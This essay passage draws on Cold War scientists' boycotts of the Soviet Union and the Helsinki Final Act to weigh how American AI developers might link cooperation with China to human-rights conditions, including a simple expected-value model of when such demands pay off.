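Andrew Sessler, one of the organisers, recalls in *Physicists and the Eternal Struggle for Human Rights* (1995) that more than 2,400 American scientists pledged to restrict their dealings with the Soviet Union after the 1978 trial of the computer scientist Natan Sharansky. They did so in support of Sharansky and the physicist Yuri Orlov. JTA's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR* reports that most said they would withhold all personal cooperation until Moscow released the two men. Andrei Sakharov, who wanted disarmament to be conditional on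 openness, helped write a smuggled letter praising the scientists. After the invasion of Afghanistan, 7,900 scientists in 44 countries joined a wider boycott.

The Soviet Union released Sharansky and Orlov in 1986 and let Sakharov return from internal exile that December. Sessler says his group had achieved its aims. But the men had waited years, and all three gained their freedom under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had many other reasons to improve relations with the West. The boycott may have made their cases harder for him to ignore.

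The US National Academy of Sciences made a narrower protest, suspending joint conferences with its Soviet counterpart in February 1980, a month after Sakharov's exile began. The science journalist Vera Rich reported in *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union* (1980) that the first meeting affected was one on lasers in Arizona. The academy left individual visits to each scientist's conscience. It also exempted a series of arms control talks that began during the suspension, because it considered them too important to stop.

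The suspension lasted until 1985. By then the academy had found its contacts with Soviet scientists too weak to help in appeals for imprisoned colleagues, so it resumed the meetings while Sakharov was still in exile. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), an account by the academy's own research arm, the appeals still got mostly discouraging answers at first. In 1988 the head of the Soviet academy publicly admitted, beside his American counterpart, that his country had treated many scientists badly.

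Some dissidents would have preferred to end scientific contacts completely. The physician Herbert Abrams reported that Orlov, soon after his release, told a committee of the academy that rejecting such contacts was the right thing to do for moral reasons. Orlov's view deserves weight because he had spent years in prison for his opinions. But refusing to discuss lasers endangered few people, while refusing to discuss nuclear war might have endangered millions, including other prisoners. The Federation of American Scientists found ways to protest without reducing exchanges.

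### Agreement and criticism at Helsinki

In August 1975 the United States, Canada and 33 European states signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and largely got it. In return, the signatories promised to respect human rights. *Helsinki and Human Rights* (American Diplomacy, 2014) notes that the document wasn't a treaty and had no legal force. Many critics thought the West had given legitimacy to Soviet domination in exchange for mere promises.

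The Soviet and East European governments published the text of the Helsinki Final Act, so dissidents could quote it back to them. In 1976 Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report violations, and others followed elsewhere in the Soviet bloc, including Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia. American embassies began assigning diplomats to keep in touch with independent thinkers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*.

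The police soon arrested Orlov and several others, and the Moscow group shut down in 1982. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 for many reasons, including economic failure. The Final Act didn't protect the dissidents who relied on it, at least for a long time, but it gave them and Western governments a standard to cite. Those governments could still criticise Moscow after signing the agreement.

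An AI agreement could borrow a little of this. If both governments promised to publish serious accidents and protect engineers who report them, a Chinese engineer would at least have an official text to quote. She would still be taking a great risk, and Beijing might refuse the clause. But the clause would directly serve the purpose of the agreement, unlike a demand for free speech.

### What leverage developers have

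American developers have less to bargain with than Congress had in 1973. Anthropic has already stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, so it can't threaten to stop. OpenAI could cut off its Chinese-owned customers in Singapore, but Beijing blocks ChatGPT at home and might welcome a ban that pushed those companies towards Chinese models. The US government controls chip exports. No developer has anything that Beijing would plausibly accept in exchange for changing its policy in Xinjiang.

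Linkage is also a worse bet when the cooperation protects both sides. Suppose an agreement is worth V to Americans and they have a probability r of getting it without conditions. Adding a demand for reform worth H changes the probability to s. The demand makes sense only if s(V + H) is greater than rV, which means:

s > rV / (V + H)

With invented figures of V = 10, H = 5 and r = 60%, the demand is worthwhile if the chance of agreement stays above 40%. If the agreement would prevent a catastrophe and V is 100, the chance has to stay above 57%, so almost any loss of Chinese interest makes the demand a mistake. The reform matters no less to the people who need it, but Americans would be risking Chinese lives as well as their own for a small chance of getting it.

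A developer can achieve more by setting conditions its partner can meet. DeepSeek can't exempt itself from the rule on socialist values, but it could agree to publish the results of joint tests, or to keep a shared tool out of products for the police. A Chinese company might secretly break such a promise, and the American developer would have little chance of finding out, so the developer should offer only methods whose misuse it could tolerate.

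Cooperation may also discourage criticism. A company that wants its scientists to keep getting Chinese visas has a reason to avoid the subject of Xinjiang. OpenAI also has customers to lose. Anthropic has fewer commercial ties to China and so can speak more freely, provided that its criticism is worth more than any cooperation lost as a result. Developers could insist that both sides of a joint project remain free to publish what they like about each other's governments. If a Chinese partner said that Beijing would never allow this, the Americans would know before they started that the project required them to keep quiet about China's government.
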